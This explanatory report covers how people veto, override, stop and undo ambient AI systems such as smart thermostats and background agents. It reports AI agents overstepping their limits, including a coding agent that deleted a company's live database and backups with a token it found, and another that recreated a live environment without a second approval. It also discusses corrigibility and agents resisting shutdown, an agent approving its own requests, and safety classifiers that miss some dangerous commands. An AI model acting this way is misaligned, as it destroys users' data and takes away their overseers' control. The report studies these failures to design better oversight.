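# Correcting, stopping and undoing AI systems that act without a user interface

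## Systems that act without being asked, and how people correct them

An ambient system acts on events, schedules or sensor data without a person prompting each action. Examples include heating controllers, home automations and software agents that run in the background. Some contain a large language model and others a few lines of rules, but nobody is talking to any of them when they act, so a person who disagrees can't object by replying. That person needs controls built separately, such as a notice with a cancel button, a dial on the wall or a log with an undo option.

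### From trigger to effect

An ambient system works in three steps: a trigger arrives, software settles whether and how to respond, and something outside the software changes.

A home automation rule is the simplest case. *Understanding automations*, part of the manual for the widely used home automation platform Home Assistant, gives the example of a rule that turns on the living room lights when a man called Paulus comes home after sunset. His arrival is the trigger, and the software then decides whether to turn on the lights by checking whether the sun has set. It checks only when the trigger fires, so if Paulus comes home before sunset, nothing happens when the sun goes down later. Whoever wrote the rule can predict all of this, but a guest sees only the lights coming on.

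A learning thermostat makes its decisions partly from data rather than entirely from written rules. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* says that the current Nest model revises its heating and cooling schedule based on residents' manual adjustments. It can also shift sleep temperatures and add energy-saving ones, using the phone's location or a motion sensor in the device. In the "Automatic" setting it makes these changes and then sends a notification, while in "Suggestions" it waits for a resident to accept or reject them. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* explains that older models turn similar adjustments on a couple of days in a row into a scheduled temperature, and use pattern matching to determine whether it applies daily, on weekdays or on one day a week. Nobody wrote the resulting rule, and a resident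 who turned the ring down on two hot evenings may not realise that doing so created it.

The third case is a software agent that watches an inbox. Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such agents, supplied the usual definition in *Introducing ambient agents* (2025). Ambient agents "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", possibly on several events at once. A chatbot starts work when a person sends it a message, whereas an ambient agent must have some other trigger, and many copies can run side by side. In Chase's own email assistant, the trigger is an incoming email. A language model works out what to do with it, and may draft a reply, flag the email or ask Chase a question. Chase's definition is narrower than the one above, which counts a thermostat as ambient even if it handles only one reading at a time.

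Agents of this third kind are now consumer products. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. They keep working after the user closes the chat and ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The research they do between conversations is read-only, according to OpenAI help pages cited in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI made them available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers at no extra cost on 2 December.

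### What a conversation supplies for free

In a chat, nothing happens until the person sends a message, so there is always a moment before the system acts. The window shows the person what they are dealing with. They can object in the same box where they typed the request, and they can scroll back through the conversation. The chat format provides all of this, whether or not anyone thought of it as a safety feature.

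Ambient systems differ in what makes them hard to correct. An automatic lighting rule takes effect too soon after its trigger for anyone to intervene, and switching the lamp off by hand doesn't change the rule. A thermostat is a physical device on the wall, but the software that rewrote its schedule has no physical form.

The record is also less complete than it looks. Home Assistant stores a "trace" of each run, a step-by-step log that users can open later. By default it keeps only five traces per automation, according to a reply in *Stored_traces*, a thread on the platform's user forum, so a rule that runs ten times a day has lost the morning's traces by evening. A trace also records what the software did, which may not match what happened in the room. Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting automations* describes traces in which an action ran without error but no device changed, because the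 target area contained no matching device.

*UX for Agents, Part 2* (Chase, 2024) proposes letting users inspect every step a background agent takes. A user who spots a wrong choice at step 4 of 10, for example, could go back to that step and correct it. This is a vendor's design goal, not a finding about how people behave, and it assumes that users will check the steps.

Researchers in human-computer interaction saw part of this problem over twenty years ago. In 2002 Bellotti, Back and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, asked what happens when input reaches a computer through sensors and no longer through a keyboard and a screen. They argued that the graphical interface had quietly answered five questions that any user must be able to answer:

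- How do I address the system, and only the one I mean?
- How do I know that it is attending to me?
- How do I get it to do something, and control what the action applies to?
- How do I know that it is doing, or has done, the right thing?
- How do I avoid mistakes or recover from them?

A desktop computer gives people a mouse and keyboard, a flashing cursor, menus, visible results, and cancel and undo commands. Without a screen, designers have to find new ways to do what each of these does.

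Bellotti and her co-authors assumed that the person starts the exchange. They wrote that computers "rarely take the initiative", and the exception they discussed was Microsoft Word's automatic formatting, where the user is watching the page as it changes. An ambient system routinely takes the initiative, usually with nobody watching. The five questions still apply when a person objects to what the system has done. To address an objection about a warm house, a resident has to know whether the thermostat's own schedule, a phone app, a home automation hub or the electricity company made the change. The question of attention is then whether anything is ready to receive the objection at that moment.

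Recovering from a mistake is harder still. Bellotti and colleagues pointed out that a person must notice the mistake in time, and must be able to specify both the action and the thing it acted on, before asking for it to be undone. They found that the sensing systems of their day had largely not addressed this, and that the designers of two well-known prototypes had not mentioned the possibility of error. They attributed the omission to the field being young and its errors having limited consequences. That explanation no longer holds for an agent with access to someone's email, because its errors can have serious consequences.

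There is some evidence that people expect more than the ability to intervene. In *Breaching the Future*, Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) showed 32 potential users deliberately utopian and dystopian scenes from an automated home. In one, windows open to regulate the temperature, but the system never discloses which measurements it is using, so the windows seem to the man living there to open at random. Participants reacted mainly to whether the behaviour was legible, respected social norms and was coordinated with the people in the house, and to who was in control. Because they were reacting to invented scenes rather than to months of living with a device, the study is better evidence of what people expect than of what they would put up with.

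### One afternoon with a home energy agent

For example, a home energy agent might have access to the thermostat, the electricity tariff and one resident's phone. On a hot weekday, it might raise the thermostat's cooling setting from 24 to 27 °C between 16:00 and 19:00 to save power.

| Time | What happens | What a person may want to do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | A price forecast arrives and the agent schedules the change | Nothing, since nobody knows yet |
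| 15:30 | A notice appears on the phone | Veto the change before it starts |
| 16:00 | The setpoint goes to 27 °C and the rooms begin to warm | Override it by turning the thermostat back |
| 16:00–19:00 | The agent keeps running and keeps checking the thermostat | Switch the agent off |
| 19:00 | The setpoint returns to 24 °C | Undo whatever the afternoon changed |
| Later | The agent prepares for the next hot day | Change what it does next time |

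Each entry in the right-hand column, apart from the first, needs a correction channel, which is a way for a person's objection to change what a system does, is doing, has done or will do. The channels are not interchangeable. A veto, for example, works only within the veto window, here the half hour between the notice and 16:00. If nobody objects by then, the change goes ahead. A resident who doesn't respond may agree, but may also be asleep, or someone else may have the phone.

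An override directly changes what the agent controls while the action is under way. Turning the dial back to 24 °C at 16:40 cools the house but leaves the agent running, and the agent may set 27 °C again at its next check. An off-switch stops the whole agent, which prevents the next check but doesn't change the thermostat setting. If no other program resets the thermostat, the house may stay at 27 °C all night.

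Undoing an action means restoring the state that existed before it. A thermostat's setpoint can be restored in a second, but the rooms take longer to return to their earlier temperature, and the hours somebody spent in a hot bedroom cannot be undone. Asking the system to change its future behaviour is a different kind of request. For example, "Not when my mother is staying" is a condition that a user cannot set with a dial.

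### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and set four minimum conditions. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems. They expected this to be hard because an agent with almost any goal will do better at that goal if it keeps running with the goal unchanged, which gives it a reason to resist correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the usual shutdown button with any request to shut down, however a person makes it.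 Most formal models of the problem assume that the request arrives.

Soares and colleagues noted that it is straightforward to make a simple agent stop when someone presses a button. Resistance becomes a problem only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. When a thermostat program ignores a resident, the usual reason is that the objection never reached it. The resident sees the same result either way, but fixing one fault does not fix the other.

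In a house, if notices stop arriving on the phone, a safety measure has broken, and the third condition would require the agent to restore it or report the fault before the next hot afternoon. All four conditions refer to programmers, but the person who is too warm is a resident, who may not have an account.

### What the incident record contains

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how correction fails in practice. It draws on two public repositories of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers searched these for 98 agent products by name, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title, which gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They excluded 255 in which the system was not an agent, no failure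 or harm occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695.

The team derived its categories from the incidents, starting with 200 chosen at random and revising the categories over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 failure modes in three groups: failures during the interaction, failures once something has gone wrong, and failures that build up over time. As a check, two authors independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes.

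They also sorted every incident by autonomy, which was low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made and high if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. They classified 453 incidents as low and 242 as high, with a kappa of 0.95. All 12 modes appeared at both levels.

Five of the modes directly concern correction. The last column, which is not part of the study, matches them to the energy agent's afternoon.

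| Failure mode | What it means | All incidents | High autonomy | Correction most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 | All of them |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 | Override |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 54 | Veto |
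| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempted stop, override or transfer to a human does not restore control | 42 | 17 | Override, off-switch |
| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy | 42 | 20 | Undo |

The other seven modes are boundary violation (261 incidents), unclear provenance of information (224), failures that go undetected (152), unclear agent role (88), behavioural drift (56), unhealthy dependency on the agent (54) and overextended authority (44). One incident can fall under several modes, so the twelve counts add up to 1,142 rather than 695.

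Nine in ten of the "no timely intervention" cases are high-autonomy, against about a third of the whole collection. Wang and colleagues observe that this fits their explanation that an agent that does more between one point of human involvement and the next can finish the consequential step before anyone looks. They attribute most such failures more to how someone configured the deployment than to the model's competence. A person may have time to object in one product but not in another, even when the same model is doing the same task. They also report that the controls people did have mostly let them either delegate fully or shut the whole system down.

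The counts can't be read as rates, because nobody knows how many agent actions went well or how many went badly in private. The repositories depend largely on press reports, which favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and they seldom include failures caught inside a company. The search also missed some incidents. In a sample of 280 records it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which would mean roughly 230 incidents are missing overall. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the categories seem more reliable than the totals.

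The bias is probably worst for the failures that matter most with ambient systems. Limited visibility has the smallest count of the twelve, but people don't report failures they can't see. For example, if a house stayed at 27 °C for three hours and its owner blamed an old air conditioner, the failure would appear in neither repository.

Many of the 242 incidents began with a person asking for something, so "high autonomy" also doesn't mean the same thing as "ambient". Wang and colleagues wanted to code background execution separately, but incident reports rarely mention it consistently enough. Their two levels also group agents whose users approved the plan beforehand with agents whose users saw only a summary afterwards, even though those users had very different chances of stopping an action. The high-autonomy cases come mostly from the later years of the collection, which runs from 2016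 to 2026, so any contrast between the levels partly reflects differences between older and newer systems.

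## Notice and veto before an action takes effect

A veto stops the change before the rooms warm up, so when it works, it is the easiest way to correct the system. But somebody has to notice the pending change, understand it and answer before 16:00.

### From a pending action to an answer

When the price forecast arrives, the energy agent stores the afternoon's change as a pending action. At 15:30 it sends a notice and starts a timer, and it accepts a cancellation until the timer runs out. At 16:00 it checks for a cancellation, then drops the change if there is one and makes it if there isn't.

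Several faults in this sequence can look like consent. If the phone is off, the notice never arrives, and the software records the same silence as if the resident had read it and didn't mind. A careful design starts the timer only once the phone confirms delivery, and drops the change if no confirmation comes. If a new forecast at 15:50 moves the plan to 28 °C, silence about 27 °C doesn't cover it, so the resident must get a new notice. If someone cancels at 15:45 while the price for 16:00 is still high, the agent may schedule the same change again, so a cancellation has to apply to the whole afternoon and not just to one entry in a queue. Conventional software can enforce these rules from outside the AI model, so that the wait doesn't depend on the agent having an incentive to wait.

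The form of the notice determines who has a chance to object.

| Form of notice | Who receives it | What it can carry | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone notification | The account holder | Full text and a cancel button | The phone is off, or other messages bury it |
| Light on the thermostat | Anyone who looks at it | That something is pending | Nobody is in the room, or nobody knows what the colour means |
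| Sound or speech | Anyone within earshot | A sentence or two | It is gone once played, and it wakes people |
| Log entry | Whoever opens the log | Everything | Nobody opens it before 16:00 |

A log gives no advance notice on its own, but a light can prompt someone to open it.

Nilsson and colleagues wrote fictional scenes about an automated home that show both too little notice and too much. In one, lights and other devices switch off without warning, sometimes while the resident is using them, which puts him in danger. In an early draft of another, he hears spoken messages all day about his car's emissions, his cholesterol and his smoking. He laughs at the first one and ignores it.

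### The veto window on the scale of automation

In 1978, long before smart homes, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea machines, one of which includes a veto window. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce the scale in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The right-hand column below applies it to the energy agent.

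| Level | What the computer does | The energy agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The resident sets the thermostat |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It shows every setting and its cost |
| 3 | Shortens the list | It shows two or three settings |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests 27 °C |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It stays at 24 °C unless someone taps "yes" |
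| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It goes to 27 °C at 16:00 unless someone taps "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It goes to 27 °C and then sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The resident has to look in the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | It sends a message only on some days |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | It goes to 27 °C whatever anyone does |

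Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The two can look almost identical on a phone, with the same text above the same buttons. But if nobody responds, the house stays cool at level 5 and warms up at level 6.

Products can skip level 6 and offer no veto window. The Nest thermostat's "Suggestions" setting is level 5, and its "Automatic" setting, which notifies residents only after it acts, is level 7.

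The scale works less well for homes because it assumes one human. The resident with the phone may be at level 6 while a guest in the back bedroom, who gets no notice and has no button, is in effect at level 10. Shneiderman (2020) objects that the scale puts automation and human control at opposite ends of one line, so that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as two dimensions and argues for designs that are high on both. The energy agent could be such a design if it planned the whole afternoon unaided and still gave everybody in the house two hours' notice and a working cancel button.

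### Experiments on consent and exception

Requiring a person's consent before an action takes effect protects people only if they can tell what they are agreeing to, and trained pilots often can't.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every scenario contained a conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

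*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expected, or carries out the instruction in an unwanted way. Pilots in the 2001 study were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts, and missed them most when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to weak feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next.

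Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection. The effect of low trust is odd, because one would expect a distrustful pilot to check more carefully.

Management by exception requires even more of the person, who has to spot the problem and act before the deadline. Cummings and Mitchell tested it in a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones. They recruited 12 people with drone, military or pilot experience, trained them for 90 to 120 minutes, and assigned three to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired by itself. Up to 30 seconds before each step, a coloured box appeared beside the drone's timeline, and the operator could use it to veto the step. Everyone did two half-hour sessions,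 one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13.

Some of those events removed a target from the list, so striking it became a mistake. Participants hit seven wrong targets out of a nominal 36 opportunities in the busier sessions, and one in the quieter sessions. Those with the veto box hit more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels, which Cummings and Mitchell take as a sign of complacency. They conclude that management by exception may not be feasible where a mistaken action would have severe consequences.

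That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment gives it little support. The difference between levels was not statistically significant, with three people in each group and eight errors in all. People at the fully manual level also made more errors than those in the middle, which complacency about automation can't explain. Some of the failures may have happened because operators had only 30 seconds to connect information from two places. The news that a target was off the list came through a chat window, while the veto box showed only, by its colour, whether the drone was about to arm or fire.

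Experiments don't settle whether consent or a veto works better. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues. Consent gave the best performance in one and made no difference in the other. In Cummings and Mitchell's own study, the level of automation closest to consent did worst in busy sessions. They attribute this to its display, which highlighted possible future bottlenecks and led people to spend their time rearranging deadlines.

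Timing is also a problem. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed air traffic system that would give aircraft more freedom over their routes and leave the controller to manage exceptions. A controller in that role has little evidence early on that anything is wrong, and may have no time left to intervene after waiting for more.

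All these people were trained and on duty, with the screen in front of them. A resident at 15:30 may be cooking, driving or asleep, so failures are probably more common in a house than in these studies.

### What a notice has to contain

The pilots' results suggest that the message should describe the planned change as well as the goal. Few people would object to "Saving energy this afternoon". Residents who object will usually do so over how hot it will get, in which rooms, and for how long. A usable notice might read, "Cooling changes from 24 to 27 °C in all rooms, 16:00 to 19:00, because electricity is expensive. This will happen unless you cancel." Below it would be one button to cancel today's change and another to choose a lower temperature.

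Without the second sentence, nobody can tell a level 5 notice from a level 6 one. A resident who mistakes the message for a request will assume that ignoring it keeps the house cool.

The drone experiment adds the requirement that the notice include anything the system has on record that might make someone object. For example, if the calendar on the same phone shows a visitor that afternoon, the notice should mention the visit, since a busy person won't connect it with the planned action.

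### When to act, ask or do nothing

Every notice interrupts somebody, so the agent needs a way to decide whether one is worth sending. Eric Horvitz supplied a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read emails and estimated whether the user wanted help putting a meeting in the calendar. The rule compares expected utilities. If p is the probability that the person wants the action, then

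EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The program computes the same sum for asking and for doing nothing, and takes whichever option scores highest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change the energy agent makes is worth 1 if the person wants it and −4 if they don't, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that interrupting the person with a question is worth −0.2. If p is the probability that the person wants the change, acting without asking is worth 5p − 4. Asking is worth p − 0.2, provided that the person answers and the agent complies. The agent should therefore do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act without asking if p is higher. If mistakes are more harmful, the upper threshold rises and the agent should ask over a wider range of p. If questions are more annoying, the lower threshold rises and the upper one falls, which narrows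 that range.

In a home, though, many questions get no answer, and the agent then needs a default. Consent and exception lead to the same result whenever the person replies correctly. They differ only when nobody replies, which leaves the agent in the same position as if it couldn't ask. Acting then beats doing nothing if 5p − 4 > 0, or p > 0.8. So the detection probability q, the chance that a person notices and can respond before the window closes, affects how often the default matters but not which default is right.

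The threshold is much higher for irreversible actions. If an unwanted deletion does 99 times as much harm as a wanted one does good, silence should count as permission only when p, the probability that the deletion is wanted, exceeds 0.99. This is the argument for requiring explicit consent before such actions.

This reasoning relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a person's silence gives no information about what they want, which is a poor assumption for a system that learns from its users' reactions. The second is that p is accurate. An agent that has misunderstood its task will overestimate p and skip the question when asking would have helped.

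### How long the window should be

Suppose that half of all notices get a resident's attention within 30 minutes, and that the chance of noticing in the next minute stays the same however long the message has been waiting. Time to notice then follows an exponential distribution, and for a window of T minutes

q = 1 − 2^(−T/30)

A 10-minute veto window reaches 21% of people, and a 60-minute window reaches 75%. Reaching 90% takes about 100 minutes. These figures depend heavily on the 30-minute median, which is only an illustration.

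| Window | Median 5 minutes | Median 30 minutes | Median 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% | 21% | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 98% | 50% | 16% |
| 60 minutes | over 99% | 75% | 29% |
| 120 minutes | over 99% | 94% | 50% |

The exponential curve probably overstates the benefit of long windows. People tend to see a notification soon after it arrives or lose it under newer ones, so the second hour is likely to add less than the formula gives. Some people will never see the notice. If only 60% of notices go to somebody who is awake, has the phone and is allowed to cancel, every figure in the column is multiplied by 0.6, so a 60-minute window catches 45% and no window catches more than 60%.

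Waiting also has a price. Let H be the expected harm if nobody intervenes, meaning the chance that the change is unwanted times what it then costs the household, and let d be the cost of each minute's delay. The total is d × T + H × 2^(−T/30), and it is lowest where one more minute of waiting costs as much as it saves:

T = 30 × log₂(0.023 × H / d)

If one change in ten is unwanted and each unwanted change costs the equivalent of $20, H is $2. If waiting costs one cent a minute, the best window is 66 minutes, and at two cents it is 36 minutes. At five cents the formula gives a negative number, so any wait costs more than it saves. The agent should then act at once or, if the harm is hard to reverse, require consent.

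The energy agent can avoid most of this trade-off. It has the forecast at 14:00 but doesn't send the notice until 15:30, which gives a q of 50%. Sending it at 14:00 would raise q to 94% without delaying the change. The agent would have to send a few extra notices on days when the forecast shifts. For any scheduled action, the window can open as soon as the plan exists. Only actions that respond to something sudden, such as an incoming email, have to trade speed against a chance to object.

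### How software agents ask

Chase describes three patterns for background agents, with examples from his email assistant. In "notify", the agent flags something it can't handle, such as a document that needs his signature. In "question", it asks for information it lacks, such as whether he wants to attend a conference. In "review", it drafts an action and waits for him to approve it, edit it or explain what to change. Chase recommends building in a mandatory review for dangerous actions such as sending email.

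None of the three is a veto window. Review is level 5, so an email that Chase never looks at stays unsent. LangChain's software saves the agent's state after each step so that the agent can stop and wait for an answer, but unanswered requests pile up. Chase's team first sent requests through the workplace chat program Slack, where they were easy to lose track of, and then built an "Agent Inbox" that lists every open request.

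The figures on how people use such controls come mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. A person starts each session, so it isn't fully ambient, but it can then work for a long time with nobody watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.

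Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but watching does not replace a veto, because an interruption comes after the agent has started. Watching also requires someone to be present, and few people will watch the longest turns to the end. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

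Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. This is Chase's "question" pattern, and it helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

When nobody is present to approve or veto an action, the system needs a default. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes describes the default for Claude Code when a script starts it without setting a mode. Recent versions refuse any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance, for example with a rule. A nightly job may therefore fail halfway through, which is usually better than an unapproved deletion.

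### Approval fatigue

Asking users to approve every step soon stops working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless and should be approved.

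In a more telling experiment from the same article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

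The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. This decline also matters for window length, because q measures only whether somebody could respond. If q is 75% and the people who look catch 13.6% of bad actions, the veto stops about one bad action in ten. Residents may read a rare message about their own bedroom more carefully than testers read their fiftieth prompt, but a household that gets such a message every day is in a similar position to the testers.

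Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, they do this because a developer who must approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. Requiring approval for every action would therefore defeat the purpose of an ambient system, which is to work unattended.

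### Asking less often, or later

One remedy is to batch requests for approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger spotted, but they do show that people read the plans. Railway, which hosts software and databases, gathers changes to a project into a set that the customer can inspect and edit before any of them takes effect, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. However, reviewers can easily miss one bad change in a large batch.

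Another approach is to sort actions by risk and ask only about the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would interrupt about eight times per thousand actions. Sorting is difficult because an action can look routine until someone knows what depends on it. Claude classified each action in that study without seeing the rest of the session.

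Anthropic's "auto mode" uses a separate classifier to check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

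The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so a tired human reviewer behind the classifier would have added almost nothing, and 110 commands would have passed both. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that the classifier is better than constantly prompting people for approval, but points to the 11% it missed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

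A third remedy is to delay an action's effect without changing how many questions the agent asks. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", so the user can cancel it if they spot a mistake. A delay suits background agents well because they can do other work while they wait. However, it has to cover every way of triggering the action, which it did not at Railway.

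### PocketOS: nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

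Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent treated the deletion as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single delete command. Wang and colleagues add that PocketOS had obtained the token to manage domain names, but that it could also be used to destroy production data.

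Railway already gave customers a 48-hour veto window when they deleted a database through its website. Deletions through its API, the interface that other programs use, took effect at once. At least one other customer had already lost a database volume this way, on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website.

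With a median of 30 minutes to notice, a nine-second window would give a q of about 0.35%. In fact q was zero, since nobody received a notice. The 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made through a web page, so it protected people, who already had to click through a confirmation, but not programs, which act faster. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

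The longer window has since confused at least one person. Deleted volumes stay in the list for 48 hours, and in another support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon took this to mean that working deletions had failed, and kept repeating the command. Railway had emailed a link for cancelling the deletion, but the list also needed a "pending" label, especially because an agent reading it could draw the same conclusion and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

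### Kiro: a second signature that nobody gave

A two-person sign-off adds a safeguard to consent by requiring approval from someone other than the person making the change. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent Kiro work on a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the engineer's permissions. The change went through without the second approval it would normally have needed.

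Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the incident affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

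The two accounts largely agree on what matters for a veto, which is that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and Kiro could use them. Wang and colleagues describe this as the agent inheriting both the engineer's access and the engineer's place in the approval process. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier rule had depended on how each person's account was set up.

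An approval step checks credentials, which don't show whether a person or a program is using them. The energy agent sends its notices to one resident's phone, which it can also access. If it can tap buttons there, it can approve its own request, and the log will record the approval as the resident's. To prevent this, approval has to require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical press on the thermostat.

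## Overriding an action while it is under way

A resident can still turn the thermostat back after an automatic adjustment has set it to 27 °C. This is probably the best-measured way of correcting an automatic action. Connected thermostats log every change to the setpoint, and North American utilities adjust thousands of thermostats at a time during demand response events, when the grid is short of power. Researchers can measure how many people reverse the adjustment and how long they take.

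### Which command wins, and for how long

The latest command usually takes precedence. In Google's Rush Hour Rewards programme, a utility notifies Google of an event and Google's servers change the setpoint on the customer's Nest thermostat. The customer can override the new setpoint by turning the thermostat or using the app.

That rule doesn't specify how long the customer's choice lasts. Thermostats handle this with a "hold", the period for which a manual setting stays in force. Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, lists four hold lengths on Ecobee thermostats. They would have very different effects for a resident who changes the energy agent's setting from 27 °C back to 24 °C at 16:40.

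| Length of hold | When it ends | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18:40 | The setpoint may return to 27 °C for the last 20 minutes |
| 4 hours | 20:40 | The agent's plan is over, but any evening schedule starts late |
| Until the next event | At the next scheduled change | The result depends on what the software counts as an event |
| Indefinite | When somebody cancels it | Until then, the house may ignore its own schedule and the next hot day's plan |

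An override that lasts "until the next event" works well if that event is the return to 24 °C at 19:00, but badly if the agent's next routine check counts as an event.

Those checks can also cause the agent to repeat the action. Suppose its program compares the current setpoint with the planned one every five minutes. At 16:45 it finds that the setpoint is 24 °C, which the resident chose, and restores the planned 27 °C just as it would after a power cut. The resident then has to turn the dial again after every check. To prevent this, the agent has to distinguish a person's change from a fault. The information it needs often exists already. For example, Ecobee's records label each change as manual, scheduled, part of a demand response event, or triggered by motion sensors or a phone's location. A manual change, like a veto, should then cancel the rest of the afternoon's plan.

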